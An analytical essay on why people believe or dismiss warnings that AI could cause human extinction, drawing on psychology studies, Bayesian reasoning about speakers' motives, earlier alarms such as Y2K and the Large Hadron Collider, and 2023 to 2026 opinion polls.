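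The general finding that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present has held up well. *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53 percent in groups. However, the smoke experiment had only eight groups of three, and most of the later studies were about helping a stranger rather than saving oneself.

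Later researchers found that who the other people are matters a great deal. Mark Levine and Simon Crowther had people watch footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they were more likely to intervene when they watched with other women, and less likely when they watched with men. Outside the laboratory, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that somebody intervened in about nine out of ten. Victims were more likely to get help when more people were there.

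None of these studies was about AI, so applying them to it requires some extrapolation. They also apply to people who are alarmed. If the actors in the experiment had run out in a panic, the participants would presumably have been alarmed too. Similarly, if we judge danger by how the people around us react, an engineer at Anthropic whose colleagues all expect a catastrophe will find one easier to believe in.

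### Unwelcome remedies and frightening news

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, tested whether people deny a problem because they dislike the solution. In one experiment in *Solution Aversion* (2014), Americans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures together with a policy for dealing with the problem. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, only 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the forecast. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55 percent did. The choice of policy did not affect Democrats' beliefs. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the problem of violent burglaries when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

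The forecast was the same in both versions, so the policy must have changed what Republicans were willing to believe, or at least to tell a researcher. But a gap of 33 percentage points is very large for a change of a few sentences. A big preregistered replication would give a better estimate of the effect's size than the original study.

Campbell and Kay did not study AI, but advocates who borrow their idea can point out that the extinction warning usually comes with demands for treaties, inspections and a halt to the training of larger models, which people who dislike government or love technology would find hard to accept. The idea explains critics on the left less well, because many of them want much tougher rules for AI companies and might be expected to welcome a new reason for them. It also fits Yudkowsky badly, because he once wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence and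 came to believe in the danger even though the remedy meant giving up his own project.

A related finding has the same weakness. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000), whose work Yudkowsky describes, gave people information about the risks or benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were greater also concluded that the risks were lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. They seemed to rely on a general good or bad feeling about the technology, and did so more when they were short of time. Yudkowsky recognises this in himself, because when he first thought about these matters, he expected more good from AI than from any other technology and wasn't anxious about it at all. This could explain why enthusiasts dismiss the warning. But people who loathe AI should then readily believe it, and in September many of them dismissed it as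 an advertisement.

Fear is the most obvious reason people might not believe that everyone is going to die. Yudkowsky suspects that the prospect is so unpleasant that people look much harder for reasons it won't happen than for reasons it might. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed something similar with a medical test. They asked students to dip a strip of paper in their own saliva and wait to see whether it changed colour, which it never did. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant bad health took longer to accept the result than those who believed it meant good health, and were more likely to repeat the test.

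Repeating a test that brings bad news is sensible. Any bias lay in the difference between the two groups, since the students who got good news could have repeated the test too. A listener can't repeat a test for superintelligence, so someone who wants more proof can go on wanting it indefinitely. That seems to describe some people fairly, but it extrapolates from an experiment with paper test strips. It also doesn't explain the criticism from people like Marcus, who finds it terrifying that AI companies carry on regardless.

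### Why people turn to motives

All this may explain why people don't believe the warning, but advocates of this view also have to explain why so many listeners go on to question the speaker's motives, which disbelief alone doesn't require.

In 1913, American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud. His company had sold shares on the promise that it would soon be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic, and the prosecutors called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". That phrase illustrates the advocates' diagnosis, in which people who find a claim absurd conclude that an intelligent man could hardly believe it and must have another motive, in this case investors' money. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his associates. The company had cheated its investors, but the prosecutors were wrong to call the claim absurd, because engineers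 at AT&T transmitted speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich gave the name "naive cynicism" to the habit of expecting other people to be more self-serving than they are. In one of their 1999 studies, husbands and wives estimated their own share of the responsibility for good and bad things in their marriage, and guessed what their spouse would claim. They expected their spouses to take the credit and avoid the blame, but people tended to claim more than their share of both, probably because they remembered their own actions best.

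Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner had found a similar error about money the year before. People greatly overestimated how much a payment would affect whether others gave blood. In 2021, Cameron Brick and colleagues successfully replicated Miller and Ratner's work in two preregistered studies, so the general claim that people overestimate the influence of self-interest is well supported.

If listeners make the same mistake about AI researchers, they will overestimate how much a salary or shares affect what Evan Hubinger says about extinction. But that is another conjecture. An error that people make on average about husbands, wives and blood donors in ordinary life may not be an error about executives, who are raising billions of dollars and whose job includes talking up their company. Knowing that listeners are too cynical in general also doesn't tell us whether they are too cynical about a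 particular executive such as Sam Altman.

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 paper *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* offers a kinder account of the suspicious listener. It explains how people cope with advertising and selling. Over a lifetime, they learn what sellers want and which tricks they use. Once people recognise something as a trick, its meaning changes for them. For example, a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment until they remember that the assistant earns a commission.

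Friestad and Wright proposed the idea without testing it in their paper. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested it in 2000 with stories about a flattering shop assistant. People thought the assistant was less sincere when a selling motive was easy to see. They were less likely to notice a hidden motive if they had something else to think about, which suggests that suspicion takes effort unless the motive is obvious.

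AI companies have an obvious commercial motive, since the person giving the warning may also be selling subscriptions, recruiting engineers and preparing a share offering. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", and people used to advertising might well become more suspicious on reading that. They can react this way without being frightened or irrational. Customers are usually right to be suspicious of sellers, but the habit misleads them when a seller is telling the truth.

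### Denial is an explanation too

Advocates who say that critics are in denial are also offering a substituted explanation. They assume that AI may well kill everyone, so when an intelligent person says it won't, they rule out the possibility that he has judged the evidence correctly and look for another reason for his view. They may guess that he is frightened, embarrassed, or too fond of technology, but these guesses don't show whether he is right.

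The explanation can also be made to fit any reaction from a critic. A calm critic can be described as in denial, an angry one as defensive, and one who argues carefully as rationalising. Yudkowsky's account of the wobbly feeling in the smoke-filled room has this problem, because someone who says he finds the evidence weak can be told that he has mistaken embarrassment for doubt.

Yudkowsky himself ends his 2008 chapter by warning against explaining away opponents' views as psychology. He tells readers to refute the other side's factual errors first, and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He imagines a critic who reads a novel about an asteroid strike and calls it a symptom of the author's inability to cope with technological society. That might be good literary criticism, but the chance of an asteroid strike depends on astronomy.

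Critics also use psychology to explain why advocates give the warning. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist and teacher, asks why knowledgeable people make extreme claims about extinction. He lists incentives such as attention, investment, and regulation that burdens competitors. He also suggests that people who get praise for a mild warning will give a stronger one next time, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the same pressure to stay consistent could apply to Ng, who has been on the other side for just as long and in 2015 publicly compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng concedes that anyone's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about the issues themselves carry the most weight.

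In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) begin by asking whether the warning is true. They cite a study in which superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent. They conclude that the threat is low and look for other causes of the public's fear, such as films, news coverage and, above all, a lack of education about AI. But a lack of education can't explain the experts' estimate. Nor is 3 percent obviously low, since few people would board an aircraft with a 3 percent chance of crashing.

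People see this kind of mistake much more easily in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this tendency the "bias blind spot" in 2002. They described several biases to Stanford students, who said the biases affected the average American more than themselves. In another study, they asked students to compare themselves with their peers, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people tend to do this, but most of the students still said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

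Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the result in 2021, and Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that people who did better on tests of thinking were no less prone to the bias. These studies were not about AI either, but they give no reason to expect clever people on either side of this dispute to be exempt. Learning about biases may not help much, and could make things worse by giving people more biases to accuse their opponents of. Yudkowsky calls research on overconfidence "dangerous knowledge" for this reason.

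That research also gives reason to doubt Yudkowsky's own confidence. His chapter describes an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, and at 1,000 to 1 they were right 81 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5 percent for superintelligence killing everyone is odds of about 200 to 1. He also admits in the chapter that he used to give a 90 percent chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and that by 2008 this seemed to him "complete gibberish".

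A quiz about causes of death is very different from an argument about superintelligence, so nobody can simply correct his 99.5 percent to 73, and even 73 percent would be terrifying. The experiment gives more reason to doubt his exact figure than his view that the risk is high.

### Telling denial from disbelief

Denial and reasoned disbelief can sound alike, and the same person may have some of each. Researchers could still tell them apart in groups of people by changing something that has no bearing on whether the danger is real and seeing whether beliefs change with it. Campbell and Kay's experiment would be easy to adapt. One group would read the evidence about AI with a proposal to ban the training of larger models, and another would read the same evidence with a proposal for more public research. If the first group thought the danger smaller, dislike of the ban would be affecting their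 beliefs. The researchers should also include advocates. Someone who already wants the AI industry to stop, perhaps because it threatens her job, may find the danger more believable when the remedy is a ban.

Such an experiment couldn't show whether a particular critic resists the warning for psychological reasons. To judge that, it helps to know what evidence he said would change his mind, and whether he changed it when that evidence appeared.

 

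Hamiel, for example, dismissed the extinction scenario partly because he saw no evidence that AI was rapidly improving itself. If that evidence appears, he should become at least somewhat more worried, though he wouldn't have to accept the whole warning, since he has other objections. A critic who moves from "AI can't write software" to "AI that writes software still has no wish to kill us" may simply be learning. It is more suspicious when a critic loses one reason after another and remains exactly as confident as before. Advocates should likewise be asked what they would expect to see if AI were going to turn out safe, and whether seeing some of it has made them any less afraid.

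Denial is supposed to protect people from distress, but many critics of the extinction warning hold the distressing belief that AI companies are already doing serious harm and getting away with it. The founders of Mechanize do have a motive to dismiss the warning, because they run an AI company and would lose a great deal if governments halted the technology. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but their point that a theory should predict something about today's AI is equally good whoever makes it.

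Whether someone is afraid or in denial doesn't determine whether their argument is sound. Even if Marcus couldn't bear to think about human extinction, advocates would still need to answer his argument.

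## Whether a suspect motive counts against a warning

Readers can check Marcus's argument without knowing anything about Marcus. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk is harder to check because it is his own judgement. Most people can only decide how far to trust him, so his employer and his shares matter. Cook (2011) points out in *Bad logic, but good statistics* that a claim made by an unreliable person isn't necessarily false, but it is more likely to be.

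### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A 5 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because out of twenty cases one goes one way and nineteen go the other. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the Bayes factor. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of notes for an MIT course, uses the example of a medical test. Half a percent of people have a disease. The test comes back positive for 99 percent of those who have it and 2 percent of those who don't, so the Bayes factor is about 50. A positive result raises the odds of disease from about 1 to 200 to about 1 to 4. The patient should be much more worried than before, though she still probably doesn't have the disease.

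A listener can treat a warning like a positive test. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives some danger a 5 percent chance and then hears a warning from an executive whose company profits from alarm. The executive would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. The Bayes factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the listener's belief should rise from 5 percent to only about 5.6 percent.

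Now suppose the warning comes from an engineer who will lose her job and her shares by giving it. She might keep quiet even about a real danger, so she warns with probability 0.5 if the danger is real. But she would hardly ever accept those losses over nothing, so she warns with probability 0.05 if it isn't. The Bayes factor is 10, and the listener's belief should rise to about 34 percent.

If 100 of 2,000 new technologies were dangerous, the executive would warn about 90 of them and 1,520 of the harmless ones, so only 90 of his 1,610 warnings would be right. The engineer would miss half the dangerous ones, but 50 of her 145 warnings would be right.

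So a suspect motive can take away nearly all of a warning's weight as evidence, leaving the listener about where he started, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. His belief should fall below 5 percent only if the executive is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. That could be true if, for example, a company advertised imaginary dangers and hid real ones for fear of lawsuits. But a critic who thinks so has to argue for it, and showing that the company makes money from fear isn't enough.

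Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page of their book's online supplement. They write that asking whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger helps us a little in judging how far to trust the executives, but not much in judging the danger. They are right, but on the same page they appeal to a Nobel laureate, a few whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers. These people's testimony is more persuasive than an executive's partly because they seem to have less to gain. For a reader who can't assess the technical arguments, motives matter more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

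### Starting from zero

The same warning has very different effects on people who start with different beliefs:

| Belief before the warning | After the executive's warning | After the engineer's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 34% |
| 20% | 22% | 71% |

Someone who gives the danger zero probability would stay at zero even after a thousand warnings, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But a person who gave it one chance in a million would reach about 50 percent after six independent warnings like the engineer's, and about 91 percent after seven.

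A person who has ruled out a real danger still has to explain the warnings. Every warning has some cause, and the probabilities of the possible causes must add up to 100 percent, so he has to divide all of it among money, ideology, films, illness and so on. Warnings from more experts won't persuade him, because he only needs an explanation broad enough to cover them all. His reasoning may be sound given his starting point, which is why arguing with him about any one expert's motives achieves little.

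The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that nobody should assign zero probability to a factual claim. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes his advice to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

Few people would insist that the probability of AI catastrophe is exactly zero. Someone who says that killer robots are not real may only mean that they are very unlikely. A strange claim also normally damages the reputation of whoever makes it, which is reasonable in moderation. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that an unexpected claim changes how reliable people judge its source to be. If a neighbour reports a tiger in the park, you should probably think a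 little less of the neighbour and also consider a tiger a little more likely. Someone who was certain there was no tiger could only think less of the neighbour. Similarly, an advocate who is 100 percent certain of catastrophe must attribute every reassurance to the speaker's denial or salary.

### Problems with the calculation

Counting expert warnings works only if the experts are to some extent independent. Two independent warnings like the engineer's would raise a 5 percent belief to 84 percent, and three would raise it to 98 percent. But if two of the three engineers believe whatever the third believes, the listener has heard only one independent warning and should stop at 34 percent.

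The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, illustrates this with a guru whose followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence that he is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees with him only 40 percent of the time, if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Her opinion counts when she has some chance of catching his mistakes, for example because she ran her own experiment or checked his reasoning for objections he hadn't considered.

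*When experts disagree* (2006) replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement would mean something if, for example, they had chosen their guru after seeing him proved right about other things. But the basic worry applies to AI. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a small number of companies, and many of them have presumably read the same authors and talked to one another, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,171 separate warnings. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, Coxon's alarm may largely repeat that of the people who first persuaded him. An engineer who arrived as a sceptic and changed her mind would add more. Critics also read and quote each other, so a listener shouldn't simply count them either.

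A second difficulty is that all the probabilities are guesses. Perhaps the engineer's friends would admire her for resigning and television programmes would invite her on, so she would give a false warning with probability 0.25 instead of 0.05. The Bayes factor would then be only 2, and her warning would raise a 5 percent belief to less than 10 percent. Much of the argument over Coxon's shares and his alleged publicist is really about the probability of a false warning, which has to be estimated before Bayes' rule can be applied.

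It may not even be clear which conclusion a motive favours. It is clear in drug research, where companies want favourable conclusions about their products. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, critics think that a frightening product attracts investors, while Newport's comparison with Ford suggests that it should drive customers away. People who disagree about that will also disagree about whether to discount a company's warnings or its reassurances.

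Many people also lack the time for any of this and need a simple rule about whom to trust. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to prefer an unbiased expert to a biased one if you have nothing else to go on. People seem to have some sense of how much weight to give such reasoning. In *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) ran three experiments on arguments that condemn an idea because Hitler favoured it. They found that people's judgements responded to the probabilities that a Bayesian would consider relevant.

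Goldman suggests that an expert's record may be a better guide than his interests. An ordinary person can't calculate the date of the next eclipse, but she can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so for AI she would have to check shorter-term forecasts, such as Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet. If she can't do that either, she could give no weight to a warning from someone with something to sell, and look for an expert who isn't selling anything. It would be a mistake to treat the seller's warning as evidence that she is safe.

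### Four earlier alarms

People have accused those who raised earlier alarms of greed or irrationality, and in several cases we now know how things turned out. We can't learn how often warnings are right from a handful of famous cases, because the answer depends on which cases we pick. If we replaced Covid-19 with the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the epidemic never came, warnings would look less reliable. To find the base rate, meaning the share of all such warnings that prove correct, a researcher would have to define a warning in advance, collect every example that fits, including forgotten ones, and decide how to count dangers that people averted. But we can use individual cases to see whether someone at the time would have done better to study motives or evidence.

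**Covid-19.** On 1 February 2020, an opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) attributed fear of the new coronavirus to how easily people remembered Ebola and Zika. Later that month Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written extensively on risk, argued in a Bloomberg Opinion column that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed "probability neglect", in which people terrified of an outcome give too little attention to how likely it is. In his main example, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18.

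We can learn something about people from the experiment, but nothing about the virus. Sunstein had said that no one could specify the magnitude of the threat, and a writer at UnHerd asked how he could then know that people were exaggerating it. Sunstein did have a point about the immediate risk to most Americans. Earlier that month, The New York Times had reported only 12 confirmed cases in the country, in a piece about how fear distorts judgement. But infections multiply, so a low count in one country was weak evidence about the following month.

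Better evidence was already available. By mid-February the virus had infected some 60,000 people and killed more than 1,300, mostly in China, according to a news summary that KFF Health News ran under a headline about "Humans' Psychological Shortcomings In Assessing Danger". That is about one death for every 46 known infections. The ratio was crude, since mild cases went uncounted and some patients had yet to die, but it was a good reason to study the virus rather than the people who feared it. To his credit, Sunstein changed his mind. He had long criticised expensive precautions against uncertain dangers, but on 26 March he published *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful* (2020).

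Opponents of climate policy have often accused climate scientists of exaggerating the danger to win grants. The suspicion is worth taking seriously. Goldman describes how a whole field competing for funding might overstate its evidence, and says that outsiders would struggle to detect it. But coal and oil companies had a lot of money at stake on the other side. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article mainly about particle physics, suggests that industry self-interest helped delay agreement that the threat was real.

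Both sides had interested parties, so comparing motives wouldn't have helped a listener much. The physics was more useful, and it predated the grants. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the Earth, and thermometers have since recorded the warming. Motives did help in judging the testimony of Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the temperature records. A foundation belonging to Charles Koch, whose company refines oil, had helped to fund his research. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans were causing almost all of it. Given his earlier doubts and his funding, he would have been unlikely to say so if the data had supported any other conclusion.

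The year 2000 bug arose because early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many machines were liable to read 2000 as 1900. In February 1999 a US Senate committee called this a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A few days later, *Darker Than You Think* (Webster, 1999), a commentary on the Senate's report, introduced its writer as the author of *The Y2K Survival Guide* and gave the publisher's web page. Consultants who warned about the bug were often selling the repair. Like the executive in the calculation, they would have been tempted to warn whether or not the problem was serious.

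Very little happened on 1 January 2000. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion preparing. The committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary, but it had reason to prefer that conclusion, having spent almost two years urging everyone to prepare. It admitted it was somewhat surprised at how well other countries had done, including some that started late. It thought last-minute repairs and backup plans might explain this, and noted that many countries had temporarily set their clocks back.

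So a cynic would have been right that people were exaggerating, but wrong to conclude that nothing needed repair. Engineers could do better than the cynic by testing the machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. Before 2000 began, analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 had lowered the figure to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times less. A problem that people have repaired looks much like one that never existed, so nobody can say exactly how much of the $100 billion was wasted.

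In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and the science writer Luis Sancho sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case without ruling on the physics, because American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine (*Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, Scientific American).

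This time, the people with the obvious motive were the ones who said there was no danger. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, commissioned the safety review, and four of the review's five authors worked there. A listener who went by motives might well have sided with Wagner. *The Black Hole Case* came fairly close to doing so. It argues that judges can't follow the physics and should instead look at factors such as groupthink, career pressure and the novelty of the theory. Its preliminary assessment on those grounds "looks unpromising for CERN", although the paper takes no position on whether to stop the collider. It also argues that judges couldn't simply pick the unbiased experts, because the experts were all "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives".

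The physical evidence was a much better answer. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, point out that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, many of them with more energy than the collider can produce. They estimate that the Earth has survived more than 3 × 10²² impacts from such rays, equivalent to running the collider's entire programme about a hundred thousand times.

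A good objection to this is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that the Earth would have stopped any black hole with an electric charge, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, would have stopped even uncharged ones. Those stars have survived too. Anyone can check much of this reasoning, and it would be just as good if Wagner had thought of it.

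The authors' interests still mattered in one respect, because a safety argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, divides the risk into two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

If one argument of this quality in 10,000 has a serious flaw, some risk may remain even when the argument's conclusion is that the risk is zero. *The Black Hole Case* describes a safety study for an earlier American collider in which physicists called a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 of destroying the Earth "a comfortable margin of error". They revised the paper after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out the problem. When authors badly want a project to go ahead, there is reason to check their work more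 carefully and to have someone else check it. That doesn't show they are wrong, and on the collider they were right.

When some people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, physicists could answer that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. Neither side in the dispute over AI has an argument that good, because there is no natural record of superintelligences, whether harmless or disastrous. Most people therefore depend more on the word of experts than they did in 2008, and have more reason to ask what those experts stand to gain.

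## Whether the public rejects the warning

Most Americans don't resist the extinction warning when pollsters ask them about it, although psychological explanations of that resistance assume that people do. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

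The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, in the week after Jacob Coxon's thread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This total includes 17 percent who chose "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

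Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow development down, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), published on 18 September. CBS News asked about harm, which is a much weaker claim than extinction. The pollster YouGov summed up British opinion after the same run of warnings in the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. On 10 September, YouGov had asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably call that realistic, so even a large majority for "realistic" wouldn't mean that most people expect it to happen.

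Some of the concern in these polls is also about a different scenario from the one advocates describe. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 percent may be thinking of people misusing AI, such as a terrorist using a chatbot.

### How the wording changes the numbers

In 2023, pollsters asked Americans different questions about human extinction from AI, and the answers varied widely. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey whose question was very easy to agree with. YouGov (2023) had earlier asked people how concerned they were, and in a separate survey asked them how likely each of several possible causes of extinction was. Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, added a time limit to its question.

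| Poll in 2023 | Adults | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Axios, July | 1,001 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% |
| YouGov, April | 20,810 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov's comparison of threats | – | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
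| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 | The same within 10 years | 9% |

Almost anyone can agree that something "could eventually" be a threat, even a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. "Concerned" is ambiguous, since people may say they are concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be so terrible even though they think it very unlikely. The question about the next ten years is much more demanding, and it is the closest of the five to what Coxon said in September 2026.

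Polls that ask whether AI is "likely" to wipe out humanity have also produced inconsistent results, even though "likely" sounds more precise than "concerned". According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. About eight months later, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Half of the people who thought this likely probably didn't change their minds in between. The polls covered different populations and described the outcome in different words, and people can choose an answer such as "somewhat likely" merely because they don't want to rule something out.

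Politico's 63 percent depends partly on such an option, because a person with no firm opinion may well choose "moderate". Without the "moderate" answers, the figure is 37 percent. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, so its 73 percent includes people who would agree with little else that advocates say.

Answers to the same survey question show that concern about AI ending the human race fell between April 2023 and December 2024. YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned in April 2023, shortly after the letter calling for a pause, and 43 percent of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). By December 2024, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, from MarketingProfs, put the figure at 36 percent of 1,110 adults. AI improved a great deal over those twenty months, so people were evidently not reacting to its abilities alone. They may have been reacting to how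 often the danger was in the news.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

In Public First's poll for Politico, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe the warning. Only 26 percent said the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important.

Yet most Americans distrust these leaders. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had not much, and 24 percent had some or a lot. If the two polls describe the same public, the 74 percent who distrust the leaders and the roughly 50 percent who think they mean what they say about extinction must overlap by at least about a quarter of Americans. These views are compatible, because a person can think that an executive is reckless and greedy and also frightened.

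Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses in general "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to do by encouraging people to use AI. Most respondents said the companies wanted to give themselves more power (78 percent) and replace human workers (78 percent), but also to advance science and medicine (71 percent) and make tasks easier (68 percent). Many people evidently attribute several motives to a company at once, but Politico's question made them choose between belief and marketing.

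The question also concerned leaders, who have much more to gain than an engineer who resigns, so some of the people who chose "marketing" might have answered differently about Coxon. Nor can we tell from the result how many people use the marketing explanation in place of a judgement about the danger. To find out, we would need Public First to publish how the 22 percent who saw little or no risk answered the question about sincerity. If nearly all of them chose marketing, that would suggest that disbelief and suspicion go together, but we still wouldn't know which came first.

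### Belief without priority

Most people who accept the warning don't treat it as a top priority. In The Argument's poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) takes its title from the voters who thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

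Those figures imply that about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 in 73). So voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone were only slightly more likely than others to consider it a top issue. The figures are rounded, so the exact percentages could differ somewhat. Most of the voters who did give AI priority apparently had something else in mind, perhaps jobs.

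It is too harsh to say that voters "don't care", because a voter with only two choices may pick more immediate concerns, such as paying the rent. In YouGov's 2023 comparison, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, yet American elections are seldom about them. The Argument's poll also came before Coxon's thread, so AI may rank higher now.

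Perhaps many people don't really believe what they tell pollsters. They may hear a question they have never considered, answer "likely" because it sounds about right, and soon forget it. The large effects of wording support this. So does Politico's 17 percent, if those people meant that AI almost certainly would destroy humanity, and not just that it almost certainly could. Pollsters could check by asking the same people again a month later. If a large share of the 27 percent had switched to "unlikely" without any news to explain it, those people probably had no settled belief. An open question, such as "What might end humanity?", would also show how many people think of AI without being prompted.

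Others may believe the warning but think they can do nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on this danger, polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Very few thought that superhuman AI would never arrive, and half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, yet nearly three-quarters still supported slow, heavily regulated development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a year later, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought that neither Donald Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough. Voters who think both parties are ignoring an issue can't easily use it to choose between them. If helplessness explains their response, they should rank AI higher among their concerns when candidates disagree about it or when they hear of a remedy that could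 work.

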